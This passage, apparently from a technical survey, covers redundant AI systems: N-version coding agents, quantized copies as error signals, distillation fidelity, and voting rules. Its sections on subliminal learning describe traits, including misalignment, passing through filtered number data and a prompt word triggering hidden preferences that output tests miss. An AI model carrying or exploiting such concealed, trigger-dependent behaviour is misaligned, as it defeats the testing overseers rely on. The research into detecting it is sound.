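*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeats the missile experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Five agent systems, running 23 models between them, wrote 69 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust from the original specification. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently.

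Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle often contains them. If two points are 4 units apart and the third lies half a unit from the midpoint between them, a circle of radius 2 is large enough, while the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. Changing the programming language did not help, as the number of inputs that made at least two programs fail was 419 in each of the three languages.

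The study also tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. One very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for over half of the single-program average, so the averages make the gain look more general than it was. Voting reliably suppressed that program's errors but did little against the common mistake, and the number of failures at the 95th percentile fell only from 429 to 419. A group in which two programs had the circle fault was about as bad as either of them alone.

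That experiment used a single specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages under three styles of prompt, and the researchers kept the programs that passed three basic tests. For two programs that fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ further tests, the expected number of shared failures under independence and its variance are

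$$E_{ij} = \frac{F_iF_j}{T} \qquad \text{Var}_{ij} = \frac{F_iF_j(T-F_i)(T-F_j)}{T^2(T-1)}$$

If two programs each fail 3 of 10 tests, they would share 0.9 failures on average by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, the overlap is three standard deviations above expectation. Across all pairs, the overlap averaged 2.04 standard deviations above expectation on ordinary tests and 3.39 on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allows.

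This baseline treats every test as equally hard, so part of the excess reflects differences in difficulty. These differences still weaken redundancy, because in Eckhardt and Lee's model they make separate versions fail together.

Nogueira and colleagues also compared the reliability gained by voting with the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of that possible gain, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the language mattered less than changing the model, and changing the prompt hardly mattered.

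No combination of models beat the best single model. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.98 alone, and the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. A developer who can identify the best model in advance would do better to use it alone, at least on problems like these. The study did not include the largest models. Their errors may be rarer, but they would be at least as correlated if Kim and colleagues are right.

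A mismatch can also exaggerate how different two programs are. In a manual check of about 650 faulty programs, the 34 for one problem failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same underlying fault of using general properties of a grid, such as its size, when the answer depended on where the values lay.

Extra versions are more dependable when the designer knows which kind of fault to guard against. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) addresses compiler bugs, which can turn correct source code into a program that silently gives wrong results. The tool uses a language model to rewrite a function in several ways, keeps only the versions that a checker proves equivalent to the original, and stops the program if their results differ. It produced 234 variants proven equivalent to the originals, from 30 functions in real software.

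A compiler bug usually depends on details of the source code, so it is unlikely to affect every variant. The variants protected against real bugs in the Clang compiler. But if the original function contains a mistake, every variant contains it too, because the tool has proved that they are equivalent to the original.

### A second opinion from a compressed copy

Copies of one model share nearly everything, so their agreement should be weaker evidence than agreement between separately trained models. Even so, many people who run a small model on their own computer have it at two precisions or could easily make a second copy. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tested whether disagreement between such copies is a sign that an answer is wrong.

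The experiment used two small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, and 8,398 multiple-choice questions on science, general knowledge and common sense. An 8-bit copy answered each question. A second copy, with 3 to 6 bits per weight, then read the same prompt. The warning score was one minus the probability that the second copy gave to the first copy's answer. If the first copy chose B and the second gave B a probability of 0.3, the score was 0.7.

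The smaller model's 6-bit copy answered 49.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 49.5% for the 8-bit copy, but it changed 15.8% of the answers. A 6-bit copy of the larger model changed 9.8% of the answers, again with almost no change in accuracy.

These figures alone limit how much agreement can prove. Let $e$ be the share of questions that the first copy gets wrong and $f$ the share on which the copies disagree. Even if the first copy was wrong in every disagreement, the share of wrong answers among the agreements is at least

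$$\frac{e-f}{1-f}$$

When the two copies of the smaller model agreed, they were wrong at least 41% of the time, calculated as (0.505 − 0.158)/(1 − 0.158). For the larger model, the minimum is 25%.

Disagreement could still help to rank answers by risk. Khan and T measured how well it does so using AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for detecting altered models. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

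The obvious rival is the entropy of the first copy's own probabilities, which costs nothing extra:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is low when one option has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread evenly across the options. With four options, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of 0.17, and four equal probabilities give 1.39.

On the half of the questions set aside for testing, entropy had an AUROC of 0.682 for the smaller model and disagreement had 0.684, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty of about ±0.01. For the larger model, the figures were 0.767 and 0.766. Combining disagreement with the model's own confidence raised the AUROC over entropy alone by 0.009 for the smaller model and 0.003 for the larger one. The larger model's gain was too small to distinguish from zero on the test half.

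Disagreement adds little to entropy because the two scores largely overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They overlap because compression mostly changes near-ties, which also have high entropy.

Warnings from coarser copies were less reliable. At 4 bits, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 36.8%, half the answers changed, and the AUROC dropped to 0.550. At 3 bits, the copy's accuracy was close to chance and the AUROC was 0.472, slightly below chance.

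Khan and T also checked whether rounding the weights reveals anything that other disturbances don't. They added random noise to the smaller model's weights, with the same average squared error as 4-bit rounding. Three noisy copies had an average AUROC of 0.597, ranging from 0.531 to 0.649, while the rounded copy had 0.550. This test showed no sign that rounding reveals more than random noise does. The comparison is rough, because equal errors in the weights did not affect the answers equally. Across all five noisy copies, including two with a different pattern of noise, between 45% and 68% of the answers changed.

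### Asking the same copy in a different order

A much better warning came from giving the 8-bit copy the same question again with the options shifted by one place. This changes the input but not the model, as Ammann and Knight had proposed for ordinary programs. The score is again one minus the probability of the original answer, now measured with the options shifted. Its AUROC was 0.732 for the smaller model and 0.809 for the larger, which is 0.049 and 0.042 higher than entropy's.

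Reordering the answer options can expose a confident mistake that both precisions share. On a question about developed countries, the smaller model's 8-bit copy gave a wrong answer a probability of 0.97 and the 6-bit copy gave it 0.96, so the two agreed almost perfectly. With the options reordered, the 8-bit copy gave that answer only 0.29. The model had apparently responded to the option's position as well as its content, and a compressed copy inherits that bias.

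The difference matters most for answers that look safe. Even on the one-third of questions where the smaller model was most confident, it was wrong 29.5% of the time. On those questions, the reordered reading had an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.673 for entropy and 0.658 for the 6-bit copy.

Khan and T then used the scores to decide which questions to send from the smaller model to the larger one. The table shows the results when the system sent the riskiest 20%. Resource use is the amount of weight data the computer has to read, where one full pass of the 8-bit small model equals 1.

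| Score | AUROC | Cost of the score | Accuracy with 20% passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.682 | 0 | 53.9% |
| Disagreement with the 6-bit copy | 0.684 | 0.76 | 54.7% |
| Reordered options | 0.732 | 1.00 | 56.7% |

Passing on a random 20% of the questions gave a score of 53.0%, and the larger model alone scored 67.5%. Reordering therefore chose the best questions to pass on. But each question costs 3.2 on the larger model, so passing on a fifth of them adds only 0.64 per question, less than either extra reading. At the same total cost as the reordering scheme, the system could have used entropy to pass on 51% of the questions and scored 61.3%. At the same cost as the 6-bit scheme, entropy would have given 59.3%.

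An extra reading with the options in a different order makes more sense when no larger model is available. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders raised the smaller model's accuracy from 49.5% to 52.3%.

### Larger models and open-ended answers

In these tests, Khan and T used two models from the same family, both tiny by current standards, and simulated quantization with simple rounding. They tested no precision between 6 and 8 bits and never combined reordered options with a low-precision copy. Larger models usually lose less from compression, so their copies should disagree less often, and agreement would then be even weaker evidence that an answer is right. If a model is wrong on 10% of questions and its copy changes 2% of the answers, at least about 8.2% of the answers on which they agree are wrong.

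The few disagreements that remain might still be good warnings. To find out, a tester would need a larger model, copies made with the quantization software that people actually use, and many more questions. The smaller model made about 2,100 mistakes on the 4,199 questions in the test half. A model that is wrong 5% of the time would have to answer about 42,000 questions to make as many.

For open-ended answers, the tester would have to compare their claims rather than their wording, and check those claims against known facts.

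The most important control would be a second, randomly sampled answer from the same copy. If it exposes as many errors as an answer from a lower-precision copy using the same compute, changing the precision adds nothing. The test should also include a reworded question and a separately trained model that uses similar compute, since the multiple-choice results suggest that changing the input reveals more errors than rounding the weights. Khan and T did not finish their comparison with repeated sampling, so it is still unknown, even for small models, whether changing the precision helps more than sampling again.

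## Whether a distilled model can stand in for its teacher

A distilled student learns its own weights, so it won't necessarily respond to every input as its teacher does. Developers often still want to rely on tests already run on the teacher.

One view is that a student can replace its teacher if it performs the task equally well. If both sort 95% of a company's emails correctly, the company can use either. The opposing view is that safety evidence gathered on the teacher applies to the student only if the two behave alike on each input. Even if the teacher refused 10,000 dangerous requests, the student may not refuse them, because it may have learned from data that contained no such requests.

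The second view requires fidelity, which is the student's agreement with the teacher whether or not the teacher is right. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which is agreement with the correct answer. Testers can measure fidelity as the share of inputs on which both models choose the same answer, or with KL divergence or total variation, using the teacher as the reference.

A simple bound shows how much fidelity a safety argument needs. If the teacher behaves badly on a share $b_T$ of some prompts, and the two models' decisions differ on a share $d$ of them, the student's share $b_S$ satisfies

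$$b_S \le b_T + d$$

Suppose the teacher complies with 0.1% of dangerous requests and the student makes the same decision on 99% of them. The student could still comply with up to 1.1%, eleven times as many. The tester has to run the student on those requests to measure the disagreement rate $d$, and could then usually score its answers directly. Calculating an upper limit from $d$ saves effort mainly when scoring takes a lot of work, for example when doctors have reviewed the teacher's answers and a program can compare the two models' decisions.

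### Students that fail to copy

Distillation often trains a student to match its teacher's probabilities. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) found that students often fall well short of this. In an easy case, a small digit-reading network was distilled into another of the same design, and with enough examples the two agreed on over 99% of test images. The paper also tested a larger network, ResNet-56, on photographs of 100 kinds of object. The student again had the same design as its teacher, so it could in principle have copied it perfectly, but the two agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even with the most training data the researchers tried.

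With little training data, the student was more accurate than its teacher. With more data, it matched its teacher more closely but became less accurate. A perfect copy would have had the teacher's accuracy, so the student could be more accurate only by giving different answers from its teacher on some inputs.

Accuracy did rise slightly with fidelity when the teacher was a group of three networks with averaged probabilities, which was more accurate than a single network. Across the experiments with groups, the student with the highest fidelity was not always the most accurate, but it was always the best calibrated, meaning that its probabilities best matched how often it was right. The calibration result comes mainly from image classifiers, so it is weak evidence about language models.

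Like raw agreement between separately trained models, fidelity needs a baseline, because accuracy alone constrains how often two models agree. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. The researchers therefore trained extra students on a different teacher. In many cases, these students agreed with the first teacher nearly as often as its own students did.

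Fidelity was low mainly because training did not find the matching weights. In one experiment, a smaller network agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With 25% or less of the teacher's weights, the student settled on a different solution. With 37.5%, it reached nearly 100% agreement. Distillation may therefore produce a much closer copy when the student starts close to its teacher, as it does when developers use distillation to keep a new model close to an old one.

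In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) studied student language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation raised the average scores of the smallest Qwen students by up to about 10%, but agreement with the teacher did not predict success. On six maths tests, the only two statistically significant correlations between agreement and success were negative (−0.63 and −0.37).

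A negative correlation between students' agreement with their teachers and their success suggests that effective students depart from their teachers' answers. However, success seems to be measured by the gain from distillation, not the final score. A student that already agreed with its teacher had less to gain, which could produce the correlation by itself.

### A guessing game between teacher and student

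Two answers can mean much the same and still be easy to tell apart. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, measures this with a game borrowed from cryptography. A referee secretly picks the teacher or the student. A judge sends up to $q$ prompts, reads the chosen model's answers and guesses which model wrote them. The judge's advantage is

$$\left|P(\text{correct guess}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

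A judge's advantage is 0 if it guesses and 0.5 if it is always right. The student is indistinguishable from the teacher within a limit $\varepsilon$ if no judge of a stated class gets an advantage above $\varepsilon$ with $q$ prompts and a computing budget $t$. The claim also applies only to a stated distribution of prompts.

Hasan generated 5,000 prompts from templates in ten categories, including coding, summaries, ambiguous requests, conflicting instructions and sensitive subjects such as medicine. He trained the students on the teachers' answers to 4,000 of the prompts and kept the other 1,000 for testing. Both teachers had 3 billion parameters, while the Qwen student had 0.5 billion and the Llama student had 1 billion.

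Hasan compared the answers' meanings with an embedding model, which converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Two of the judges were small classifiers, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, trained to label a single answer as the teacher's or the student's. The third, a Llama model, saw both answers and had to pick the teacher's. It judged only the Qwen pair.

| | Qwen before distillation | Qwen after | Llama before distillation | Llama after |
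|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning | 0.788 | 0.862 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Advantage of DistilBERT | 0.278 | 0.098 | 0.149 | 0.045 |
| Advantage of RoBERTa | 0.084 | 0.053 | 0.157 | 0.001 |
| Advantage of the Llama judge | 0.158 | 0.081 | – | – |

Distillation made the students harder to recognise, but most of the judges kept some advantage. The Llama judge's figures should be read with caution because they leave out many prompts. Language models often favour an answer because of its position, so Hasan asked the judge twice, with the order swapped, and kept only the prompts on which it picked the same answer both times. These made up 64% of the prompts before distillation and 53% after. On the rest, the judge was right in one order and wrong in the other, and counting them as half right reduces its advantage to about 0.10 before distillation and 0.04 after.

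A low advantage applies only to the judges tested. A tester who used only RoBERTa would have concluded that the Llama student was indistinguishable from its teacher, yet DistilBERT could tell them apart slightly better than chance. Hasan acknowledges that human experts or judges that adapt their prompts might find more differences.

The limit on prompts matters just as much. After distillation, DistilBERT correctly labelled single answers from the Qwen pair 59.8% of the time. If its errors were independent and equally common for both models, a majority vote over 101 answers from the same model would be right about 98% of the time. The advantage would rise from 0.098 to about 0.48 without any change to either model.

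For the Llama judge, the clearest remaining differences were in style and format, prompts with typing errors or noisy instructions, technical subjects, and coding. Its choices were closer to chance on sensitive subjects, ambiguous requests, general questions, and summaries. However, when Hasan broke down a classifier's results by category, its accuracy for Qwen was highest on sensitive subjects, at 58.3%. The samples in each category are small, so the ranking is uncertain.

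More training prompts did not make the student's refusals much more like the teacher's. As the number of prompts rose from 500 to 4,000, the similarity in meaning between the Qwen student's answers and the teacher's rose from 0.834 to 0.863. Their agreement on whether to refuse or give a guarded answer stayed between 86% and 88% under every method of choosing the prompts. By the bound above, this allows the student's rate of unsafe answers to exceed the teacher's by 12 to 14 percentage points. The actual excess may be much smaller, since some disagreements could be cases where only the student refused.

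### Refusals in distilled reasoning models

Several studies have examined the safety of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which has become a common teacher. R1 is an open reasoning model, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six of these students with the same models before distillation. The students were 2.17% less accurate at identifying risky content and scored 1.29% and 4.93% lower on two measures of refusal. The paper also gives averages for seven R1 models. If the seventh is R1 itself, the averages imply that the teacher scored about 68% and 67% on the two refusal measures, while the students averaged 59% and 51%. In that case, distillation would have made the students less like their teacher on refusals, perhaps because few of the training examples called for a refusal.

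Adding the teacher's safe answers to the training data may not be enough to make the student safe. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a student that trained on safe responses from R1 and still produced harmful ones. The researchers traced this to the reasoning before the answers, where they identified five risky patterns, including a lack of safety awareness. A developer who checked only the final answers would have missed these patterns. Filtering out every example that contained one would have left only 6.6% of the data.

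A student's refusals may also depend on small differences in wording. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that, on some prompts, the first sentence of reasoning determined whether an 8-billion-parameter student of R1 refused. Opening sentences with similar meanings consistently led to opposite outcomes. Another student of R1 showed the same pattern, while in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the decision developed more gradually. The paper suggests distillation as one possible cause, since a student can learn to imitate the form of careful reasoning without its function. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distillation.

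Further training can restore some safety. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on safe reasoning the model generated itself. On a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student, the method lowered the average safety score, where lower is safer, from 50.24% to 42.20% and raised the reasoning score from 53.77% to 57.30%. On an 8-billion-parameter student, a rival method that uses a larger teacher had a safer average than ThinkSafe (13.59% against 19.09%) but a lower reasoning score (64.51% against 67.57%). These results compare students with one another, so they do not measure whether any student refuses the same requests as R1.

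Average scores on reasoning can also hide losses on hard questions. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sorted questions by how often the original small model solved them. A model distilled only on reasoning patterns improved mainly on the easier questions and often got worse on the hardest ones. DeepSeek's own distilled model improved at every level of difficulty, which the paper attributes to new knowledge the model gained in training. A developer who relies on a student's average score should therefore check the hardest inputs separately.

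### Habits that students inherit

Students also acquire habits that the task does not require. *ReJump* (2025) compared the structure of models' reasoning and found that distilled models mostly resembled their teachers more than the models they started from. They picked up their teachers' tendency to keep checking and reasoning after reaching an answer.

*When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for inherited habits in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling external tools. Every agent has to call the cancellation tool to cancel a flight, so two agents that both call it may have nothing else in common. Some agents look up the reservation first to double-check it. The researchers treated a tool as required if every model that completed the task had used it, and as optional if only some had. They measured how often two models made the same choice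 about the optional tools.

One study compared 17 other models with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on customer-service tasks. The version of Kimi K2 that reasons before answering matched Claude Sonnet's optional choices 82.6% of the time, compared with 81.0% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1. Including required tools would have inflated the figures for other companies' models by 12.2 percentage points on average.

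Yang and colleagues tested in a controlled experiment whether distillation can cause such similarity. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 task records from Claude Sonnet. On a combined score for tool choice, order of calls and reuse of results, the Qwen model's similarity to Claude Sonnet rose from 0.59 to 0.72. Its similarity to DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. On a standard measure that compares whole sequences of calls, its similarity to both models rose, probably because it had become better at the tasks and made more of the required calls.

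This is good evidence that a student can pick up a particular teacher's behavior, though it comes from only one student and one teacher. The evidence that Kimi K2 learned from Claude is weaker, because other shared training data could also explain the resemblance.

Inherited habits could also undermine a redundant system whose designers chose models from different companies hoping for independent errors. The tool-use results are mixed. On tasks that both models in a pair completed, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet agreed on 66% of optional choices, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet agreed on 20%. On tasks that both failed, Kimi K2 agreed with Claude Sonnet on 36% of these choices and with GPT-5 on 39%, so its failures resembled Claude Sonnet's no more than GPT-5's, at least in the choice of tools.

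### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Reading a student's training data does not always reveal what the student will inherit from its teacher. Cloud and colleagues described such a case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeats and extends their experiment. The researchers instruct a teacher to love an animal, such as owls, and then have it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers. A student that starts from the same base model trains on the remaining outputs without seeing the instruction. When asked about animals afterwards, the student often names owls.

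The transmitted trait can be harmful. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites two studies that found misalignment, a tendency towards harmful goals or behaviour, passing from teacher to student in this way. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences also pass between models that process images, and that the effect is stronger when the student trains on more of the teacher's data.

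Whether a trait passes depends heavily on how the student trains. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition to each weight matrix. The addition is

$$\Delta W = BA$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the rank. A matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million weights, but a rank-1 addition to it has only 8,000 adjustable numbers. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with rank-1 additions named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. A student that could adjust all its weights did so 3% of the time.

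This is surprising because limiting how much a model can change should limit side effects. Feng and colleagues found the opposite with other restrictions too, including penalties on large weight changes. They suggest that restrictions favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simpler way to reproduce its numbers than memorising them. Their figures are close to the worst case because, for each set-up, they report results at the training speed that transmitted the trait most strongly while the student still wrote coherent text.

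Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer of a trait peaks at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappears when all the weights can change. Feng and colleagues dispute this. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose, and training all the weights also transmitted the trait, given far more data. Their result is more convincing on this point because low ranks need a higher learning rate, so using a single rate for every rank puts them at a disadvantage.

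The other important condition is a shared base model. Transfer through numbers is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, though Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different ones. One possible explanation is that a model's weights link unrelated tokens, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers. A student with the same links could then acquire the preference for owls by learning those numbers. Another possible explanation is that transfer depends on the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. According to Nief and colleagues, earlier researchers removed the effect by excluding those positions from training.

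Filtering has also failed with ordinary text. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday instructions while favouring a target, such as the United Kingdom. Researchers removed every answer that mentioned the target, then had a language model that knew the target remove subtler signs. Students still acquired the preference. Later work found that people and models could often spot remaining traces in these answers, so better inspection might catch some of them, though lists of three-digit numbers contain no comparable text to inspect.

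### Looking inside the student

The remaining option is to test the student, but the trait may not show in its outputs either. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves. During training, each student had a fixed system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) that identified it as either Qwen or ChatGPT. The table shows how often the students' answers mentioned a wolf after training. The original model mentioned one in 8.9% of its answers.

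| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (rank 32) | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT (rank 8) | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

A tester who used only the Qwen prompt would have concluded that the second student liked wolves less than the original did. The result also depends on how the question is asked. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and other everyday answers.

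Model diffing compares the internal workings of two related models to find what training changed. The experiments by Nief and colleagues are a simple case because each student is the original model plus a LoRA addition that the researchers can switch on or off at each token. In students trained under the Qwen prompt, most of the animal preference remained when the addition was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, but the preference almost vanished when the addition was active everywhere except at that word.

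They then copied some internal values from a student with the trait into the original model, which was running under the ChatGPT prompt without any trained addition. The original model then showed the preference too. The trained addition could therefore produce a signal that induced the preference under a prompt where the student itself seldom showed it. An output test under the ChatGPT prompt would have missed both this signal and the fact that the word "Qwen" triggered the behaviour.

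Such experiments can be misleading. Parts of a network interact, so switching one off may disrupt others, and Nief and colleagues warn that some other combination of parts might also produce the effect. Copying values from one model into another can show that the signal is sufficient to cause the behaviour, but it can also create a state that neither model would reach in normal use, so users may never encounter that behaviour.

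Other forms of model diffing learn a shared list of features, which are recurring patterns in the two models' internal values, and look for features that only one model uses. The training penalises active features to keep the list readable. Because of this penalty, a feature that both models use can appear to belong to only one, so a researcher has to check each apparent difference against the models.

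Nief and colleagues also knew which animal to look for. An auditor who doesn't know what a student has inherited must search for differences without a target. The search is harder if the student differs in design from its teacher, because the auditor then has no simple addition to switch off and can't directly match the two models' internal values.

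## What to do when copies disagree

A running system has to respond as soon as its copies disagree, while an auditor can spend weeks studying a difference between two models. If the system has only two copies, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. For the same reason, sailors had an old rule never to carry two chronometers, only one or three.

Two channels are enough if the system can stop safely or hand over to something else. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes Airbus flight controls in which one computer monitors another of a different design. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the pair shuts down and another pair, with a different mix of software functions, takes over.

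The replacement for a faulty copy must not have the same fault. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, two units with identical hardware and software ran in parallel, and the same design fault made both fail in quick succession (De Florio, 2000, *A Fault-Tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications*).

### What each rule costs

A system that cannot stop when its copies disagree can take the majority output of three channels, use the output of a trusted reference, or pass the question to a person or a stronger model.

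Suppose a system answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Every channel gets the same 8,000 right. On the other 2,000, each channel is wrong a quarter of the time, independently of the other channels. The table shows the expected results, assuming that a person who settles disagreements gets a tenth of them wrong.

| Rule | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, no check | 500 | 0 |
| Two channels, stop if they differ | 125 | 750 |
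| Two channels, use the reference's answer | 500 | 0 |
| Two channels, ask a person if they differ | 200 | 0 |
| Three channels, take the majority | 313 | 0 |
| Three channels, stop unless all agree | 31 | 1,125 |

Stopping on a mismatch prevents 375 of the 500 wrong answers a single channel would give, but also withholds 375 right ones. Compared with a majority vote, it gives about 188 fewer wrong answers but leaves 750 questions unanswered. Stopping is therefore better only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as no answer, leaving aside the cost of the third channel that voting requires.

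If $p$ is the chance that a channel is right on one of the hard questions, the chances of a wrong answer are

$$\text{pair that stops: } (1-p)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{majority of three: } (1-p)^2(1+2p)$$

The majority is wrong up to three times as often as the pair. Bishop gets the same ratio for whole programs, where $p$ is the chance that a program contains no fault. That calculation includes only unsafe outcomes, so it omits the pair's main drawback, lost service.

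Using the reference's answer keeps all of the reference's errors. The comparison then only monitors the other channel, such as a compressed copy being tested. Asking a person gives few wrong answers and every question still gets an answer, but someone has to settle 750 questions, and users have to wait. Asking a stronger model is faster, but it may make the same mistakes as the channels. The earlier tests on small models also showed that a model's own uncertainty can identify the questions to escalate about as well as disagreement does, without extra computation.

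In this example, two wrong channels always agree because there is only one wrong answer. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) therefore treats agreement and correctness separately when few outputs are possible. With ten possible answers and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, two wrong channels would match one time in nine. The pair that stops when its channels disagree would then let through about 14 wrong answers instead of 125.

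More possible answers also make it harder to reach a majority. If three models label a traffic sign A, B and C, a vote decides nothing. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) proposes adding up the models' probabilities, weighted by how reliable each model is. Suppose three equally weighted models give these probabilities:

| | Stop | Give way | Speed limit |
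|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Model 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Model 3 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Total | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.80 |

Each model gives its highest probability to a different sign, but "stop" has the highest total. The method always produces an answer, so one overconfident model can decide the result. If the third model had given "speed limit" a probability of 0.98 and the other two signs 0.01 each, "speed limit" would have won with a total of 1.18.

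When the outputs are numbers, the system can take the median. If three channels report altitudes of 10,000, 10,004 and 57,000 feet, the median is 10,004, while the average is about 25,700. As long as only one channel is faulty, the median equals one of the values from the two working channels or lies between them. Using the median also means nobody has to decide how close two values must be to count as equal.

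Systems that watch for danger need a rule for how many detectors must raise an alarm before the system acts. deVadoss and Artzt point out that a majority rule reduces false alarms but can miss a real hazard that only one specialised detector picks up. Suppose five detectors each catch 90% of hazards and raise a false alarm on 1% of safe inputs, with independent errors. Acting on any single alarm misses one hazard in 100,000 and gives a false alarm on 4.9% of safe inputs. Requiring three alarms misses 0.86% of hazards and gives a false alarm on about one in 100,000 safe inputs. In Canada's CANDU nuclear reactors, each of the two different protection computers triggers its own shutdown mechanism, so there is no vote between them.

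An object detection system with several models can keep the detections made by at least one model, by most models or by all of them. Nagao and Machida suggest using coverage and certainty to choose among these rules in advance. In their three-model systems, higher coverage correlated with a higher detection score when the system kept detections from at least one model or from most. When all three models had to agree, the correlation was weaker (0.412) and certainty was the better guide.

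Some systems check answers directly instead of voting. In a recovery block, one program produces a result and an acceptance test checks it. If the result fails, the system restores its earlier state and tries another program, until a result passes or no programs are left. De Florio mentions complex applications in which this method alone handled over 70% of failures. The method depends on a good test, which is easier to write for code or a sorted list than for medical advice. Unlike a vote, the test can accept different correct answers.

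A vote is a poor way to settle disagreements during testing. If two programs share a mistake and outvote the correct one, the testers never find the fault. In one project, engineers investigated all three programs after every mismatch and found 31 of 33 known faults. In two other experiments, testers counted a fault as found only if the majority was right, and they detected 18 of 27 faults and 123 of 270. Bishop thinks the difference in procedure may explain part of the gap. The engineers in the first project also retested the programs after each repair, which exposed faults that earlier faults had hidden.

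### When every channel is right

Redundant programs can disagree even when none has failed. Suppose two correct programs calculate a boiler's temperature and must open a valve at 100 degrees. They round differently, so one gets 99.99 and keeps the valve shut, while the other gets 100.01 and opens it. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that it is impossible to guarantee consistent results when programs make decisions by comparing numbers of limited precision.

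Adding a tolerance only moves the point at which the programs can disagree. If both treat anything from 99.95 upwards as 100, they agree when one computes 99.99 and the other 100.01, but they now disagree when one computes 99.94 and the other 99.96. Allowing for small differences in the final outputs doesn't help either, because "open" and "shut" are opposites.

The channels can instead exchange their numbers before the decision, agree on one, and all use it. This requires a cross-check point at every important decision. Bishop warns that these points constrain the programs' design and could make the programs less diverse.

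Sometimes more than one decision is also correct. At a railway junction, a program may stop either of two trains and let the other pass. The channels then have to choose one complete plan, because separate votes on each signal could combine parts of different plans. Taking the median is no safer. If one channel steers 10 degrees left around an obstacle, another steers 10 degrees right and a faulty one steers straight ahead, the median is straight ahead, into the obstacle.

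Disagreements between copies matter less when new data arrive constantly. When a reactor is in a borderline state, its protection system can acceptably either shut it down or keep it running, so a disagreement only causes a short delay until conditions change. Railway signals are either on or off, so the copies have no values to round differently.

Correct replicas of a language model can disagree when the two leading tokens are nearly tied. The system can prevent this by making one replica use the other's token, as LLM-42 does when its verification pass replaces a draft token. Doing the same with separately built models would remove the diversity they were chosen for, so the system has to compare their answers by meaning.

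### Whether two texts mean the same

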